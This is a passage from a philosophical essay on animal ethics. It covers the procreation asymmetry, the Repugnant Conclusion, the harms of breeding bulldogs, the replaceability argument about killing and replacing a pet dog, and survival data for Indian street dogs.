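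Yet the view may also lead to the Sadistic Conclusion. Suppose suffering counts double when we create a life. A puppy with 6 units of pleasure and 4 of pain has a life worth living, but it scores 6 − 8 = −2, so it would be wrong to breed it. Six such puppies score −12. One puppy with 1 unit of pleasure and 6 of pain scores 1 − 12 = −11, so breeding it would be less bad than breeding the six whose lives are worth living. McMahan acknowledges this danger and has argued elsewhere that the view can avoid it.

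In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer instead proposes that future suffering can require us not to create a life, while future happiness can justify creating one but never require it. A puppy's good years could then justify breeding it despite its ear infections, but nobody would have to breed it. This may be the best way to keep the asymmetry without condemning nearly all breeding, though it needs an explanation of why happiness can justify an act without ever requiring it.

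### Two buttons

Adelstein (2024), in *The Sequence Argument Against the Procreation Asymmetry*, tries to show that even the belief that creating happy individuals is neutral leads to problems. The original argument is about people, but it works equally well for Bess. One button raises Bess's welfare from 10 to 11 and creates a puppy with a welfare of 5. Pressing it makes a second button available, which lowers Bess's welfare back to 10 and raises the puppy's to 15.

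Pressing the first button seems good, since it helps Bess and harms nobody. The puppy is then certain to exist, and giving it 10 units matters more than giving Bess 1, so pressing the second button seems good too. Bess ends up back at 10, and there is a new puppy at 15. Adelstein adds that if two acts are each worth doing, a single act with the same combined effects must also be worth doing. Here that single act just creates a happy puppy, so there is some reason to create one.

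A defender of the asymmetry might say that creating a puppy can't be compared with not creating one, so a small benefit to Bess isn't enough to decide whether we should press the first button. But the benefit to Bess can be as large as we like, provided that the puppy's later gain is larger.

A better reply is that someone who knows that they will press both buttons also knows that Bess will gain nothing, so they have no reason to begin. Adelstein compares this to a woman who plans to have a baby partly because it will bring a stranger a small gift. When someone offers to swap the gift for a benefit to her baby 20 million times as large, she agrees that it is an excellent offer and therefore decides not to have the baby. Her choice sounds absurd, but it is less odd than it seems if the asymmetry is true, because she was having the baby partly for the stranger's sake and now the stranger will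 get nothing. It is still hard to accept that a chance to do more good should leave her with less reason to act. Adelstein's argument counts against the asymmetry but doesn't disprove it, because its defenders may be willing to accept this result.

Adelstein goes further and argues that it is worth creating anyone whose lifetime welfare exceeds what the creator gives up. This claim needs stronger premises. It also implies that an owner has good reason to endure 39 units of misery to create a puppy whose lifetime welfare is 40 units, which few owners would accept.

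### The owner who has to breed

Moral actualism, another popular way to support the asymmetry, counts only individuals who actually exist, and who exists can depend on what we choose. It holds that an act is permissible if no alternative would have been better for those individuals. If an owner breeds a miserable puppy, the puppy exists and its misery counts, but if an owner doesn't breed a happy puppy, there is no puppy to have lost anything.

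Campbell and Kaczmarek (2025) show in *The Parent Trap* that theories of this kind can require people to procreate. Their example is a woman with a genetic disease, but I will use a dog breeder and keep their numbers. The breeder can leave her bitch unbred, breed from her as she is, or first pay for a ruinously expensive treatment that would make the same puppy healthy.

| Choice | Breeder's welfare | Puppy's welfare |
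|---|---|---|
| Don't breed | 10 | Doesn't exist |
| Breed without the treatment | 12 | −1 |
| Treat, then breed | 2 | 10 |

If the owner doesn't breed her dog, only her own welfare counts, and she acts wrongly because she would have been better off with a sick puppy, at 12 instead of 10. If she breeds without the treatment, the puppy counts too, and she acts wrongly because their total of 11 is less than the 12 that treatment would have produced. The asymmetry was meant to permit her not to breed, but she can avoid doing wrong only by breeding and paying for the treatment, which leaves her far worse off than if she had never bred.

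Campbell and Kaczmarek try two repairs to the theory, but these make it permissible to create a life of extreme misery whenever this slightly benefits the person who creates it. Their argument covers only theories that make right and wrong depend on what we actually choose. Frick's theory isn't one of these, and they say that theories like his do capture the asymmetry but have problems of their own.

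People may not share the intuition all this work is meant to protect. Campbell and Kaczmarek mention an experiment in which Dean Spears found that most participants gave answers contrary to the asymmetry, although Jonas Aaron objects that the experiment didn't really test it. Chappell (2016), in *Rethinking the Asymmetry*, argues that the asymmetry appeals to us only at first, and that a more mature common sense doesn't include it. Part of its appeal may come from the separate idea that nobody should have to bear children. That idea is a strong reason for a woman to object to a duty to procreate, but it has little bearing on whether one more happy dog is a good thing.

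### Is it different for animals?

People who accept the asymmetry for humans often seem to relax it for animals. Suppose a clinic could create ten children, nine who would be happy and one who would live a short life in agony. Most people would be horrified if the clinic went ahead and said that the nine made up for the one. But if a charity restores a wood, knowing that most of the deer born there will do well and a few will starve, many people would think the happy deer make up for the starving ones.

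This difference is hard to justify. The nine happy children don't make up for the tenth's agony because the tenth gets nothing from their happiness, and a starving deer gets nothing from the happy deer either. The fact that animals have little sense of themselves over time doesn't seem to justify pooling their pleasures and pains. As Harman's example of the cat's surgery suggested, an animal with no lasting self couldn't be compensated for its pain even by its own later pleasure, let alone by another animal's.

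Some of the difference may be because we imagine the clinic choosing to create the tenth child, but the charity only letting deer breed. A puppy farmer is more like the clinic. If one puppy in each litter of ten has a disease that leaves it in constant pain, the happiness of the other nine isn't much of a defence.

### Very many small lives

Anyone who rejects the asymmetry because happy lives add value has to consider how far to take that idea. On the total view, 1.1 million dogs with a welfare of 0.01 each are a better population than 1,000 dogs with a welfare of 10 each, because their total welfare is 11,000 rather than 10,000. Yet each dog in the larger population has a life only just worth living. Derek Parfit described this result for human populations and called it the Repugnant Conclusion. He pictured a drab world of "muzak and potatoes" with so many people that it would count as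 better than a world of ten billion people with excellent lives.

*Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* discusses a worse version, the Very Repugnant Conclusion, on which enough lives barely worth living can make up for any number of hellish ones. If 1,000 dogs each had a welfare of −100, then on the total view 11 million dogs at 0.01 would more than compensate for them, which an owner of one of the 1,000 would find hard to accept.

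O'Brien considers what the total view implies when it is applied to every species. Suppose we replace a million happy humans with two million chimpanzees, each more than half as happy as a human, and then replace those with four million dogs, each more than half as happy as a chimpanzee. These ratios are only illustrative, but total happiness rises at each step. Eventually we reach trillions of simple animals, perhaps oysters, each with very little happiness, and the total is still higher than it was with the humans. If welfare is not discounted because of species, the total view implies that this is an improvement.

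Philosophers who accept the Repugnant Conclusion for humans can say that it will never affect what anyone does. The Earth probably couldn't support the trillions of people required. Crowding might reduce welfare so much that the total fell, and getting people to have that many children would take monstrous coercion. O'Brien argues that these replies mostly fail for animals. Farmers already raise tens of billions of chickens and between 51 and 167 billion fish a year, and they closely control the animals' breeding. Small animals also need few resources.

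To show how this might work, O'Brien compares humans with mice. A person eats about 1.8 kilograms of food a day and a mouse about 3 grams, so one person's food would feed 600 mice. Even if a person enjoyed a meal 100 times as much as a mouse does, the mice would get six times as much pleasure from the same food. O'Brien then assumes that a mouse's feelings can be a quarter as intense as a human's, based on estimates for pigs and chickens by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. If so, 600 contented mice would have 150 times as much welfare at any moment as one equally contented person.

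The estimate is very rough, and food is a small part of what a good life costs, since someone also has to clean 600 mice, keep them warm and separate the ones that fight. But the comparison would still favour the mice unless their care cost 150 times as much as their share of the food budget suggests, or their feelings were far fainter than O'Brien supposes. A supporter of the total view who wanted to do as much good as possible would have to take colonies of happy mice seriously. The philosopher Jeff Sebo extends the idea to insects and calls the result the "rebugnant conclusion".

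If human pleasures such as music and philosophy are worth vastly more than anything a mouse can feel, O'Brien shows that the total view would favour filling the planet with people instead of mice. It would treat wild places, and animals such as dogs, as wasted space except where they made people happier. O'Brien finds both worlds unappealing and takes this as a reason to doubt the total view. But they are unappealing partly because they get rid of nearly every other species, and someone might value variety as well as welfare while still believing that a happy animal improves the world.

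*New article on the Repugnant Conclusion of Effective Animal Altruism*, which summarises a paper in the *Journal of Animal Ethics*, makes a related argument that if we should always choose whatever produces the greatest net welfare for animals, we ought to build more large indoor farms. The author presents this as a counterintuitive result for advocates to examine. The argument assumes that the animals' lives there are worth living, which many people who have seen such farms would deny.

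If the procreation asymmetry is true, none of this arises, because there is no reason to create the mice. This is one of the main reasons philosophers keep trying to defend the asymmetry.

### Does breeding a bulldog harm it?

The philosopher Clare Palmer asked this question in a 2012 paper. The obvious answer is yes. Breeders have given the English bulldog a very short muzzle, a heavy head and folded skin, and many bulldogs struggle to breathe. Dan O'Neill and colleagues at the Royal Veterinary College reported in 2022 on the records of 2,662 English bulldogs and about 22,000 other dogs under veterinary care in the UK. The bulldogs had about twice the odds of having at least one diagnosed disorder in a year. Their odds were about 19 times as high for the breathing disorder associated with flat faces, and 38 times as high for infected skin folds. Only about one in ten was over eight years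 old, compared with a quarter of the other dogs. Kendy Teng and colleagues, also in 2022, put a bulldog's life expectancy at birth at 7.4 years, against 11.2 for dogs in general. (These two age figures probably exaggerate the difference, because a breed that has recently become fashionable has more young dogs in it.)

Suppose that a bulldog, Winston, gets breathless on warm days and has sore skin, but still has a life worth living. To say that breeding him harmed him seems to mean that it made him worse off. But if his breeder had chosen a longer-nosed sire, a different, healthier puppy would have been born. Winston's only alternative was never to exist. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. Palmer concluded that if harming means making worse off, the claim that Winston was harmed appears false, though the feeling that his breeder did something wrong remains.

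On the total view, the breeder went wrong by producing a puppy with a welfare of, say, 3 when another at 8 was available, because this makes the world worse even if no puppy is worse off. On the prior-existence view, the breeder did nothing wrong to any puppy, since each puppy's existence depended on the breeder's choice. That seems too lenient, and defenders of the asymmetry have worked hard to avoid it. *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* (Frick, 2020) presents a theory meant to fit both the asymmetry and the non-identity problem, and Pummer claims that his own theory does so too.

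McMahan has an example that fits flat-faced dogs rather well. A couple know that any child they conceive now will have almost no sense of smell and so will enjoy food less. If the woman first takes medicine for six weeks, they will have a different child with a normal sense of smell. Most people think the couple should wait, but also that they needn't have a child at all. If there is a reason to create the happier child instead of the less happy one, it is hard to see why there is no reason to create the happier child instead of nobody. McMahan takes this as support for the view that there is some reason to create happy lives.

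Another possible answer is that a breeder harms Winston simply by causing him to exist in a condition that involves pain, whether or not he could have existed without it. That seems right if his life is so bad that he would have been better off dying at birth. It is less clearly right if his life is good on the whole, because every dog's life involves some pain.

Breeding bulldogs can also harm dogs that already exist. Katy Evans and Vicki Adams reported in 2010 that, in a survey of British pedigree breeders, 86% of bulldog litters were delivered by caesarean, because the puppies' heads are large and the mothers' pelvises are narrow. The mother would have existed anyway, so breeding her can clearly leave her worse off. Likewise, an owner who refuses Winston an operation to widen his airway can leave him worse off. A buyer can avoid the problem by choosing a healthier breed, because preferring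 a dog that can run in hot weather doesn't require proof that Winston was harmed by being bred.

### Should there be pets at all?

The legal scholars Gary Francione and Anna Charlton love their own dogs but think that we should look after the pets that exist and breed no more. In their view, domestication violates animals' rights however kindly people treat them. Richard Healey reaches a similar conclusion by considering the power that owners have. An owner decides when a dog eats, where it sleeps and whether it goes out, and enforces these decisions with leads and kennels. Power over people needs a justification, and Healey sees no reason to think that power over animals is different.

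Richard Chappell replies that the justification is obvious. A well-kept pet has a good life, probably the best realistically open to an animal of its kind, since the alternative for a dog is usually to be a hungry stray with worms. Chappell thinks that if a supposed right works against the interests of the animal that has it, we are mistaken about the right. Brief restraint, such as being tied to a lamppost for a few minutes, hardly shows that a dog should never have been born.

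Chappell's argument is well supported for dogs that already exist, and Francione and Charlton would agree that people should keep caring for them. For future dogs, the argument depends on the value of creating happy lives. If the asymmetry is right, letting the spaniel die out deprives no spaniel of anything, and only people who would have liked one lose anything. If McMahan is right, something good for dogs would be missing from the world, though this would matter less than the suffering of dogs alive now.

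Frick's account of standards helps explain the case against pets. When we breed a dog, we become responsible for meeting its claims on us. If dogs had a claim not to be under anyone's control, breeding one as a pet would violate that claim, however happy the dog was. It would be wrong in the same way as making a promise you know you will break. But it is doubtful that dogs have such a claim. Adults object to being controlled partly because they have plans of their own and can run their own lives. A dog has wants, and an owner who never lets it choose which way to walk is probably treating it badly, but it can't keep itself safe from traffic or chocolate. Small children also need to be controlled, and we don't conclude that it is wrong to have them.

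A more practical argument against breeding pets doesn't depend on rights. People who praise pets' good lives usually picture a spaniel on a sofa, not its mother in a puppy mill, an unwanted dog or a dog left alone for ten hours a day. Other animals are also killed to feed pets that eat meat. Chappell treats this as a separate question, and would rather that owners paid to reduce the harm than that pets disappeared. That is reasonable, but it means that the total view doesn't automatically favour more dogs. If a puppy's life adds 10 units of wellbeing, but its food and its mother's confinement reduce other animals' wellbeing by 15, breeding it makes the world worse by 5 units on the total view.

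## Can creating a new animal make up for killing one?

Moss is a healthy seven-year-old spaniel with about six good years ahead of him. His owner has room for only one dog and would prefer a puppy, so she painlessly kills Moss in his sleep and orders a puppy from a breeder. The puppy, which wouldn't otherwise have existed, will have twelve good years. If happy lives add value to the world, as they do on the total view, she seems to have exchanged six good years for twelve. Most people would still think she had done something terrible, but it is hard to explain why it was wrong.

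Replaceability is the claim that someone can morally offset killing an animal by creating another with an equally good life. Philosophers have mostly argued about it when discussing meat, but the reasoning applies equally to pets.

### The logic of the larder

Jeremy Bentham, the founder of classical utilitarianism, wrote in 1789 that people may eat animals because it benefits us and the animals "are never the worse". He thought that animals don't dread the future as we do, and that a death at our hands is usually quicker than one in the wild. Delon, in *The Replaceability Argument in the Ethics of Animal Husbandry*, counts this as an early version of the argument. But Bentham's point was that death doesn't harm animals, which would leave nothing for a new animal to make up for.

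The idea that farming does animals a favour by creating them came a century later. In 1895 the philosopher D. G. Ritchie asked whether there would be any sheep or cattle in a world of vegetarians. A year later the essayist Leslie Stephen wrote, "The pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon". He added that the pig benefits overall, despite its early death.

Henry Salt, a campaigner for animals, called this argument "the logic of the larder". His main objection was that it compares existence with non-existence. Someone who is alive can be glad to have lived, but an animal that never existed cannot have missed anything. He also pointed out that the same reasoning would excuse people who bred slaves and parents who treated their children however they liked.

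The objection about non-existence proves less than Salt wanted. If we can't compare never existing with a life, we can't say that a puppy facing nothing but agony would be better off unborn. And as McMahan argues, a life can be good for a puppy without being better for it than never existing. The point about slaves and children is a stronger objection to Stephen, because a farmer who has given a pig a good life can still choose not to kill it. But it doesn't answer someone who thinks the next pig makes up for the loss of this one. Peter Singer agreed with Salt in *Animal Liberation* (1975), then changed his mind while writing *Practical Ethics* (1979), partly because of Derek Parfit's work on the non-identity problem.

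### Singer's argument

When he wrote *Practical Ethics*, Singer was a preference utilitarian, which means he judged acts by how far they satisfy the preferences of everyone they affect. The argument, as Singer (2011), in *Taking Life*, presents it and McMahan (2025), in *Are animals*, reconstructs it, goes roughly like this:

1. Killing someone who wants to go on living is wrong because it frustrates that preference.
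2. An animal that isn't aware of itself as existing over time can't have that preference, so killing it instantly and painlessly doesn't frustrate it.
3. Its death still prevents the pleasure it would have had. But this loss is impersonal, meaning that the pleasure would have been just as valuable in any other animal's life.
4. Creating a happy animal adds value of the same kind. If it is bad to create a miserable animal, it is hard to see why it isn't good to create a happy one.
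5. So if killing one animal is what allows another to exist, and the new one's life contains at least as much good as the old one would still have had, nothing is lost overall.

Singer supports the argument with a comparison to sleep. An animal of this kind falls asleep with no expectations about waking, and wakes with no awareness of having existed before. From the animals' perspective, if someone killed a group of them in their sleep and replaced them with new ones, this would be no different from losing and regaining consciousness.

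The animals wouldn't notice, as the comparison shows, but they could still lose something. The deprivation account implies that Moss loses six good years, whether or not he ever thinks about them, and a puppy's happiness doesn't give them back to him. David Sztybel, a philosopher who commented on Singer's chapter, objected similarly by comparing a long happy life to an anaesthetic, which is in a dog's interest even if the dog doesn't understand surgery. Singer replied that he wasn't sure there is any sense in which such an animal has an interest in living on but a merely possible animal has no interest in coming to exist. Much of the disagreement between him and his critics is about this. To most people, though, the two animals seem very different, because only the one that exists can be deprived.

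Singer also holds that whatever is true of animals must be true of humans with similar minds. He imagines parents who can order a clone of their child to supply the child with organs later. The clones' minds never develop beyond an infant's, and they live happily until someone painlessly kills them. If replaceability justifies killing happy pigs, it also justifies killing these clones, unless being human matters in itself. Many people will take this as a reason to doubt the argument about pigs.

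### Are dogs aware enough to be irreplaceable?

Singer told Sztybel emphatically that he wasn't denying that dogs have preferences about the future. In another comment on the chapter, the philosopher Lori Gruen argued that even a puppy that wants a cuddle has an interest in living, because a dead puppy can't have one. Singer replied that animals can anticipate the future to different degrees. He said that killing an animal that anticipates it even a little is wrong, though less seriously wrong than killing a being that anticipates it more clearly and further ahead.

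Dogs may want future events, such as their owner's return, but there is much less evidence that they see themselves as existing over time. So on Singer's view, killing Moss probably frustrates some preferences, but not a preference for continued life.

If Moss lives out his remaining six years, his owner can get a puppy then. Whether she does that or replaces him now with a puppy that would live for twelve years, she will have one happy dog throughout the next twelve years. At 10 units of welfare a year, that comes to 120 units. On the total view, killing Moss therefore achieves nothing, and giving any weight to his frustrated preferences, even if they are small, makes it wrong.

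The result would be different if the new puppy were much happier than Moss. Suppose that Moss's preferences about the future count for 40 units, and that the new puppy and any later one would enjoy each year twice as much as he does. Replacing him now would then add 60 units of enjoyment, which outweighs the 40. Singer accepts that his view doesn't rule out killing one being to replace it with another whose life would be much better. Anyone who thinks it would be wrong to kill an ageing spaniel to make room for a much happier one needs another theory.

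### Hart's objection and the debit view

Singer thought that people, unlike simpler animals, are not replaceable, because they want to go on living. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart doubted that a utilitarian could say this. If other people's preferences can outweigh someone's wish to live, Hart asked, why can't the preferences of a new person who is created to take their place and will want to live just as much?

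Singer's answer was the debit view, the idea mentioned earlier that satisfying a new preference only pays off a debt. We don't make ourselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water to drink. We may take a walk to work up an appetite for a good dinner, but only because we already want the pleasure of eating well. If a wish to live counts for 100, the two ways of counting give different results:

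| | Frustrating the old person's wish | Creating and satisfying the new person's wish | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the debit view | −100 | +100 | 0 |
| On the debit view | −100 | −100 + 100 = 0 | −100 |

On the debit view, satisfying the new person's wish doesn't make up for frustrating the old person's. The view also fits the procreation asymmetry, because a miserable child's frustrated wishes leave debits that nobody can cancel, while a happy child's satisfied wishes only cancel the debits they created.

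But Singer saw that, since nobody satisfies every desire, the view implies that it would have been better if none of us had been born. He compared a universe with no conscious life to one with billions of people who enjoy love, good work and great art but can't satisfy all their desires. It seemed obvious to him that the second is better, so he accepted that some things, such as pleasure and perhaps friendship and knowledge, have value that doesn't depend on preferences.

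### McMahan's critique

McMahan argues that the debit view has a worse problem. If satisfying a desire never leaves us better off than before we had it, then as far as preferences go, no life could be worth living or creating. McMahan allows that the view is right about some desires, such as ordinary thirst, but it can't be right about all of them. It is no more believable for dogs, since a dog that spins in circles on hearing the word "beach" doesn't seem to have acquired a debt.

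McMahan argues that adding a separate value for pleasure doesn't solve Singer's problem, because Singer then has to say how pleasure weighs against unsatisfied desires. If the pleasure in a new life can outweigh the desires that will go unsatisfied in it, then the pleasure in enough new lives can outweigh one existing person's wish to live, and people are replaceable. If no amount of pleasure can outweigh an unsatisfied desire, people aren't replaceable, but it is wrong to have children, since every child will have some unsatisfied desires.

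Singer has largely conceded this. In *Foreword to the Special Issue of Ethics & Bioethics (in Central Europe)*, Singer (2025) says that McMahan "ably indicates the difficulties" of combining the two kinds of value, and that he is now a hedonistic utilitarian, who thinks that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves. That removes the problem of comparing the two kinds of value, but also the special protection for people. As Delon notes, on Singer's newer view people are in principle replaceable too, though less easily than other animals, because their lives are richer and killing them has more side effects.

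McMahan also rejects the support Singer drew from the non-identity problem. Singer borrowed Parfit's case of two women. The first is pregnant and can take a pill that will spare her child a disability. The second isn't yet pregnant and can avoid the same disability by waiting three months to conceive, in which case she will have a different child. Most people think it would be equally wrong for the first not to take the pill and the second not to wait. Singer concluded that benefits to someone we create can matter as much as benefits to someone who already exists, which replaceability requires.

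But exactly one child exists whatever either woman does, whereas replacing Moss adds a dog that would not otherwise have lived. McMahan uses another pair of choices to show why this matters. Parfit thought we have as much reason to create someone who will live to 80, instead of someone else who will live to 60, as to save a 60-year-old who will then live to 80. Even if he is right, it is hard to believe that we have as much reason to create an extra person who will live to 60 as to save a 20-year-old who will then live to 80, though each act produces sixty years of good life. So a breeder may have strong reason to choose a healthier puppy over a sicker one, but this doesn't show that an extra puppy can make up for killing a dog.

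### McMahan's limited replaceability

McMahan still thinks Singer was partly right. When doctors find that a fetus has an incurable condition that would make the child's life short and its quality poor, many people think the woman has a reason to end the pregnancy and conceive another child. Anyone who agrees accepts that some human beings are replaceable.

To explain this, McMahan combines the idea behind his time-relative interest account with his view that we have less reason to create happy individuals than to benefit existing ones. A fetus or a newborn has very little connection to its future, so its interest in living is weak. The reason to create someone better off can override that interest when only one of them can live.

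To see what this means for Moss, suppose that the puppy would be his owner's last dog, and that if she doesn't replace him now she never will. Moss's six years are worth 60 units, and with the invented connection of 0.3 used earlier for a dog at the vet's, his interest in living comes to 18. The puppy's twelve years are worth 120 units. How much that counts depends on how far we discount the reason to create:

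| A benefit to a new animal counts for | Reason to create the puppy | Moss's interest in living | Stronger reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter as much | 30 | 18 | Creating the puppy |
| A tenth as much | 12 | 18 | Keeping Moss |

The two reasons balance at a discount of 0.15. If Moss's connection to his future is 0.6 instead, they balance at a discount of 0.3. Nobody knows the right discount or how strong Moss's connection is, so we can't tell from interests alone whether he is replaceable on McMahan's account.

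A person's interest in living is strong, but creating enough happy new people could still outweigh it. McMahan therefore thinks that there are also moral constraints against killing, which can forbid it even when it would produce more good. In his view, the strength of a constraint depends on the individual's moral status, which comes in degrees and depends on its psychological capacities. These constraints aren't absolute, but they are strong enough that replacing a person is never permissible in practice.

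Moss would get weaker protection than his owner but stronger protection than an animal with no awareness of itself. This seems to explain our reaction to his case better than Singer's account does, because it treats killing him as a wrong done to him and not just as a waste of good years. But it also gives newborn babies weak protection for the same reason, and many people will not accept that.

### Refusing to count the new animal

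Another way to reject replaceability is to deny that the new animal's happiness can count in favour of the killing. Tatjana Višak does this in *Killing Happy Animals* (2013), arguing that bringing an animal into existence neither benefits nor harms it. On this view, utilitarians should make existing animals as happy as they can, but needn't create as many happy animals as possible. Killing Moss deprives him of six good years, and breeding the puppy doesn't make up for that, however happy it will be.

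This protects every sentient animal, from mice to people. But if Višak relies on the prior-existence view, she also faces its difficulty in explaining why it is wrong to create a puppy that will have nothing but pain. Delon notes that once the puppy exists it is wrong to make it suffer, but if a genetic defect causes the suffering, it may be too late for anyone to prevent it. Višak has tried to make her view fit our judgements about non-identity cases, but Heikkinen (2025), in *Can We Eat Animals Whose Existence Depends on It?*, thinks the attempt fails. Someone who accepts the procreation asymmetry can reject replaceability more easily, because that view also implies that the new puppy's happiness gives Moss's owner no reason to kill Moss.

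*Against Animal Replaceability* tries to block the argument without giving up the total view. Miguel first points out that a new animal can't justify a killing unless it exists because of the killing. In 2017 someone shot a lynx that had escaped from an animal park in Wales. If another lynx had happened to be born at the park just afterwards, its happy life would not have helped justify the shooting.

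Miguel then argues that even when the new animal does depend on the killing, its life isn't a consequence of the killing alone. Injecting Moss doesn't produce a puppy unless somebody also orders one, mates two dogs and rears the litter. Miguel proposes that what follows from a sequence of actions isn't a consequence of any single action in it. If so, the puppy's happiness is irrelevant to whether the injection was permissible. Miguel defends this restriction with the case of a rescuer who saves someone's life when a stranger has resolved to kill somebody else if the rescue succeeds. It would be strange if the stranger's plan made the rescue wrong.

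The restriction seems too strong, though. A vet's cut to remove a dog's tumour would be just an injury if nobody then took the tumour out and stitched the wound. We could avoid this problem by judging the operation as a whole, but then Moss's owner could ask us to judge the killing and the breeding as a whole. Miguel anticipates this and answers that a single wrong act may make a sequence wrong even if its overall results are good. That may be true, but we would need an independent reason to think that killing Moss was wrong.

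### "He wouldn't have lived at all"

Stephen's remark about the pig's bargain also suggests a defence that doesn't depend on creating a new animal. If Moss's owner had wanted a dog for only seven years, and had ordered him from the breeder on that basis, she could say that Moss has nothing to complain about, because without her plan he wouldn't have had a life. The philosopher Loren Lomasky defends eating meat in this way, arguing that a practice is acceptable if it benefits both people and animals.

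Podgorski's *The Diner's Defence* shows why this doesn't follow. It describes a society in which parents love their first two children but have more only because they enjoy abusing them, and kill them once they can fight back. The later children are glad to be alive, and none of them would exist without the custom. Yet the custom is plainly monstrous, because once a child exists, its parents can choose not to abuse or kill it. Similarly, Moss exists because of his owner's plan, but his existence didn't depend on the injection, and she could have kept him when the day came.

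Podgorski thinks that the defence does work for people who buy meat. He grants that animals have the same moral status as people, that death is as bad for them as for us, and that creating new animals doesn't make up for killing others. But the animal whose meat is in the shop is already dead, and buying the meat can only lead farmers to breed more animals. Unlike a farmer, a shopper can't give an animal a longer life without preventing its existence. Podgorski concludes that the shopper doesn't harm the animals if their lives are worth living.

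We can test this by imagining a company that breeds dogs, hires them out to families and painlessly kills each one at age seven. If a family's advance booking leads the company to breed a dog called Moss, then on Podgorski's reasoning the booking does not harm him, because he would never have lived without it. The company still wrongs him when it kills him. An owner who orders a dog and later kills it is in the family's position when she orders it and in the company's when she kills it.

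Heikkinen points out that the defence is limited. Milk is harder to defend than meat because demand for milk leads farmers to impregnate cows that are already alive. Buying a puppy is often more like buying milk, since demand for puppies can lead breeders to put an existing bitch through another litter. The defence also leaves open whether we should stop farmers from killing animals, so someone might be free to buy meat but still obliged to vote for a ban on slaughter.

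Heikkinen also argues that the defence appeals partly because there is a farmer to blame, and tests this with an example that has no farmer. Customers order chickens from an automated farm, which makes each egg with a 3D printer. The birds' lives are just worth living, and their hearts fail when they reach the right size. Nobody kills them, and these particular birds couldn't have had better lives. If Podgorski is right, nothing is wrong here, but Heikkinen expects readers to be uneasy. A dog designed to die in its sleep at seven would probably trouble most people too. This reaction isn't decisive, because people buy bulldogs, which don't live much longer on average, though perhaps that should trouble them more.

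The human version is harder to accept. Heikkinen imagines children bred for their kidneys, who live in a pleasant kindergarten, suffer from painful diseases, and die naturally at seven after lives that were worth living. None of them could have lived longer, so none has the kind of complaint that Podgorski recognises. One reply is that it is wrong to use children merely as a means. But if animals have the same moral status as people, as Podgorski grants, it is also wrong to use animals that way. Limiting this protection to humans would mean giving up Podgorski's attempt to defend meat without ranking humans above animals.

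Heikkinen also objects that if an act is wrong only when it leaves some individual with a complaint, then it is not wrong to leave future generations a badly damaged planet, as long as our choices also change who is born and those people's lives are still worth living. Podgorski accepts this consequence. Heikkinen thinks it is far too much to accept for the sake of defending meat-eating, and most people who worry about climate change would agree.

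### Does creating a dog give its owner a licence to kill it?

Mund (2023), in *Contingent Existence, Worthwhile Lives, and Humane Animal Slaughter*, focuses on the person who does the killing. In his main example, Calvin orders a chicken from Frank, a humane farmer, so Frank breeds Connie. She has one pleasant year before Frank slaughters her, and would otherwise have had five more. Mund thinks Calvin may not have wronged Connie, since he couldn't have given her a longer life, whereas Frank could have given her one by continuing to look after her.

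Frank might reply that if he hadn't killed Connie he would have turned her loose to starve, so a quick death was the best thing for her. Mund compares him to an angry man who slaps you and then says that otherwise he would have stabbed you tomorrow. Just as the man should neither slap nor stab you, Frank should have neither killed nor abandoned Connie, because anyone who knowingly creates an animal that needs care takes on a duty to provide it or find someone else who will. The duty doesn't require Frank to let his child go without medical treatment to feed a hen, but Mund thinks he should give up luxuries such as yearly holidays or a second car.

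Mund also describes a society of "Maximally Convenient Pet Ownership", which is very close to the case of Moss. People buy dogs and cats, give them happy lives, and painlessly kill them when a long holiday or a house move makes them slightly inconvenient. Later they buy another. The animals wouldn't have existed without this custom, and their short lives are good. Mund thinks the owners still wrong the animals, because they put a little convenience ahead of years of happy life. This is hard to deny even if animals have no rights, as Mund assumes for the sake of argument.

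Mund even argues that having created an animal makes killing it worse. If two owners kill identical dogs to save themselves the same trouble, and one ordered the dog specially from a breeder while the other's was a stray that had followed them home, Mund finds the first killing worse. Some people will see no difference, since each dog loses the same years. But it would be odd to think that ordering the dog made killing it better, as the defence from a good life requires.

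Mund assumes that killing an animal painlessly wrongs it unless there is a substantial justification, and he allows that the good lives of future animals could be part of that justification. His argument therefore defeats the claim that Moss has been compensated in advance for his death, but not the claim that a happier puppy could justify it. The second claim requires the puppy's life to depend on Moss's death, which is rarely the case with pets. If Moss's owner can find him another home, she can get the puppy and Moss can still live his remaining six years.

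## Are the lives that animals actually lead good enough to create?

The arguments about breeding and replacing animals mostly assumed that the animals would have good lives. The puppy that replaced Moss, for example, was stipulated to have twelve good years ahead of it. In practice, we have to find out whether an animal's life would be good, and even supporters of the procreation asymmetry need to know which lives are bad. People who accept the same theory can disagree about whether there should be more pigs because they disagree about what pigs' lives are like.

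### Dogs on the street

Most dogs in India live on the street. *Technology for Improving Street Dog Welfare and Capturing Data in Digital Format* (2022) gives estimates of 62.1 million street dogs and 13.9 million owned ones. Street dogs get little or no veterinary care and face traffic, parasites and rabies.

Many free-ranging dogs die before they grow up. Paul, Sen Majumder and colleagues (2016), in *High early life mortality in free-ranging dogs is largely influenced by humans*, followed 364 pups from 95 litters in seven parts of West Bengal. They walked the same streets two or three times a day and told the pups apart by their coats. Half the pups had gone by 82 days, and only 69 (19%) were still there at seven months.

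Some of the missing pups may have lived. People, mostly children, often carry pups off, and the researchers counted these as dead because most are soon abandoned and starve. Of the 320 pups whose sex they recorded, 119 died of natural causes, were run over or were killed by people. People took another 47, and 85 disappeared for unknown reasons. Paul and colleagues attribute 63% of all losses to human influence, but this seems to include pups that went missing. People took, killed or ran over 86 of the 251 pups lost from this group, about a third.

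Later work also suggests that many street dogs die young. The 2022 paper cites findings that 18% of Indian street pups survive a year and that a spayed female lives 3.8 years on average. In *Demographic characteristics of free-roaming dogs (FRD) in rural and urban India*, pups and young dogs made up only 17% of the dogs in a rural area and 18% in a city, possibly because so many die early. Survival also varies by place and year, and *Abundance, survival, recruitment and effectiveness of sterilization of free-roaming dogs*, a Brazilian study, found that it varied even over short periods. Dog-like animals don't always lose most of their young. *The successful reintroduction of African wild dogs* reports that 23 of the 29 pups this pack-living species had in a Mozambican park in 2019 reached their first birthday.

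Owned dogs live longer than street dogs, but a long life can still be a frustrating one. *The Role of Emotional Suffering in the Animal Kingdom* (Veit, 2025) describes a questionnaire that measures frustration in pet dogs, which show it by snarling, lunging on the lead or digging at a barrier. Street dogs can usually go where they like and have other dogs for company, so pets aren't better off in every respect. Survival figures also don't measure how either dog feels on an ordinary day.

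### What early deaths do to the average
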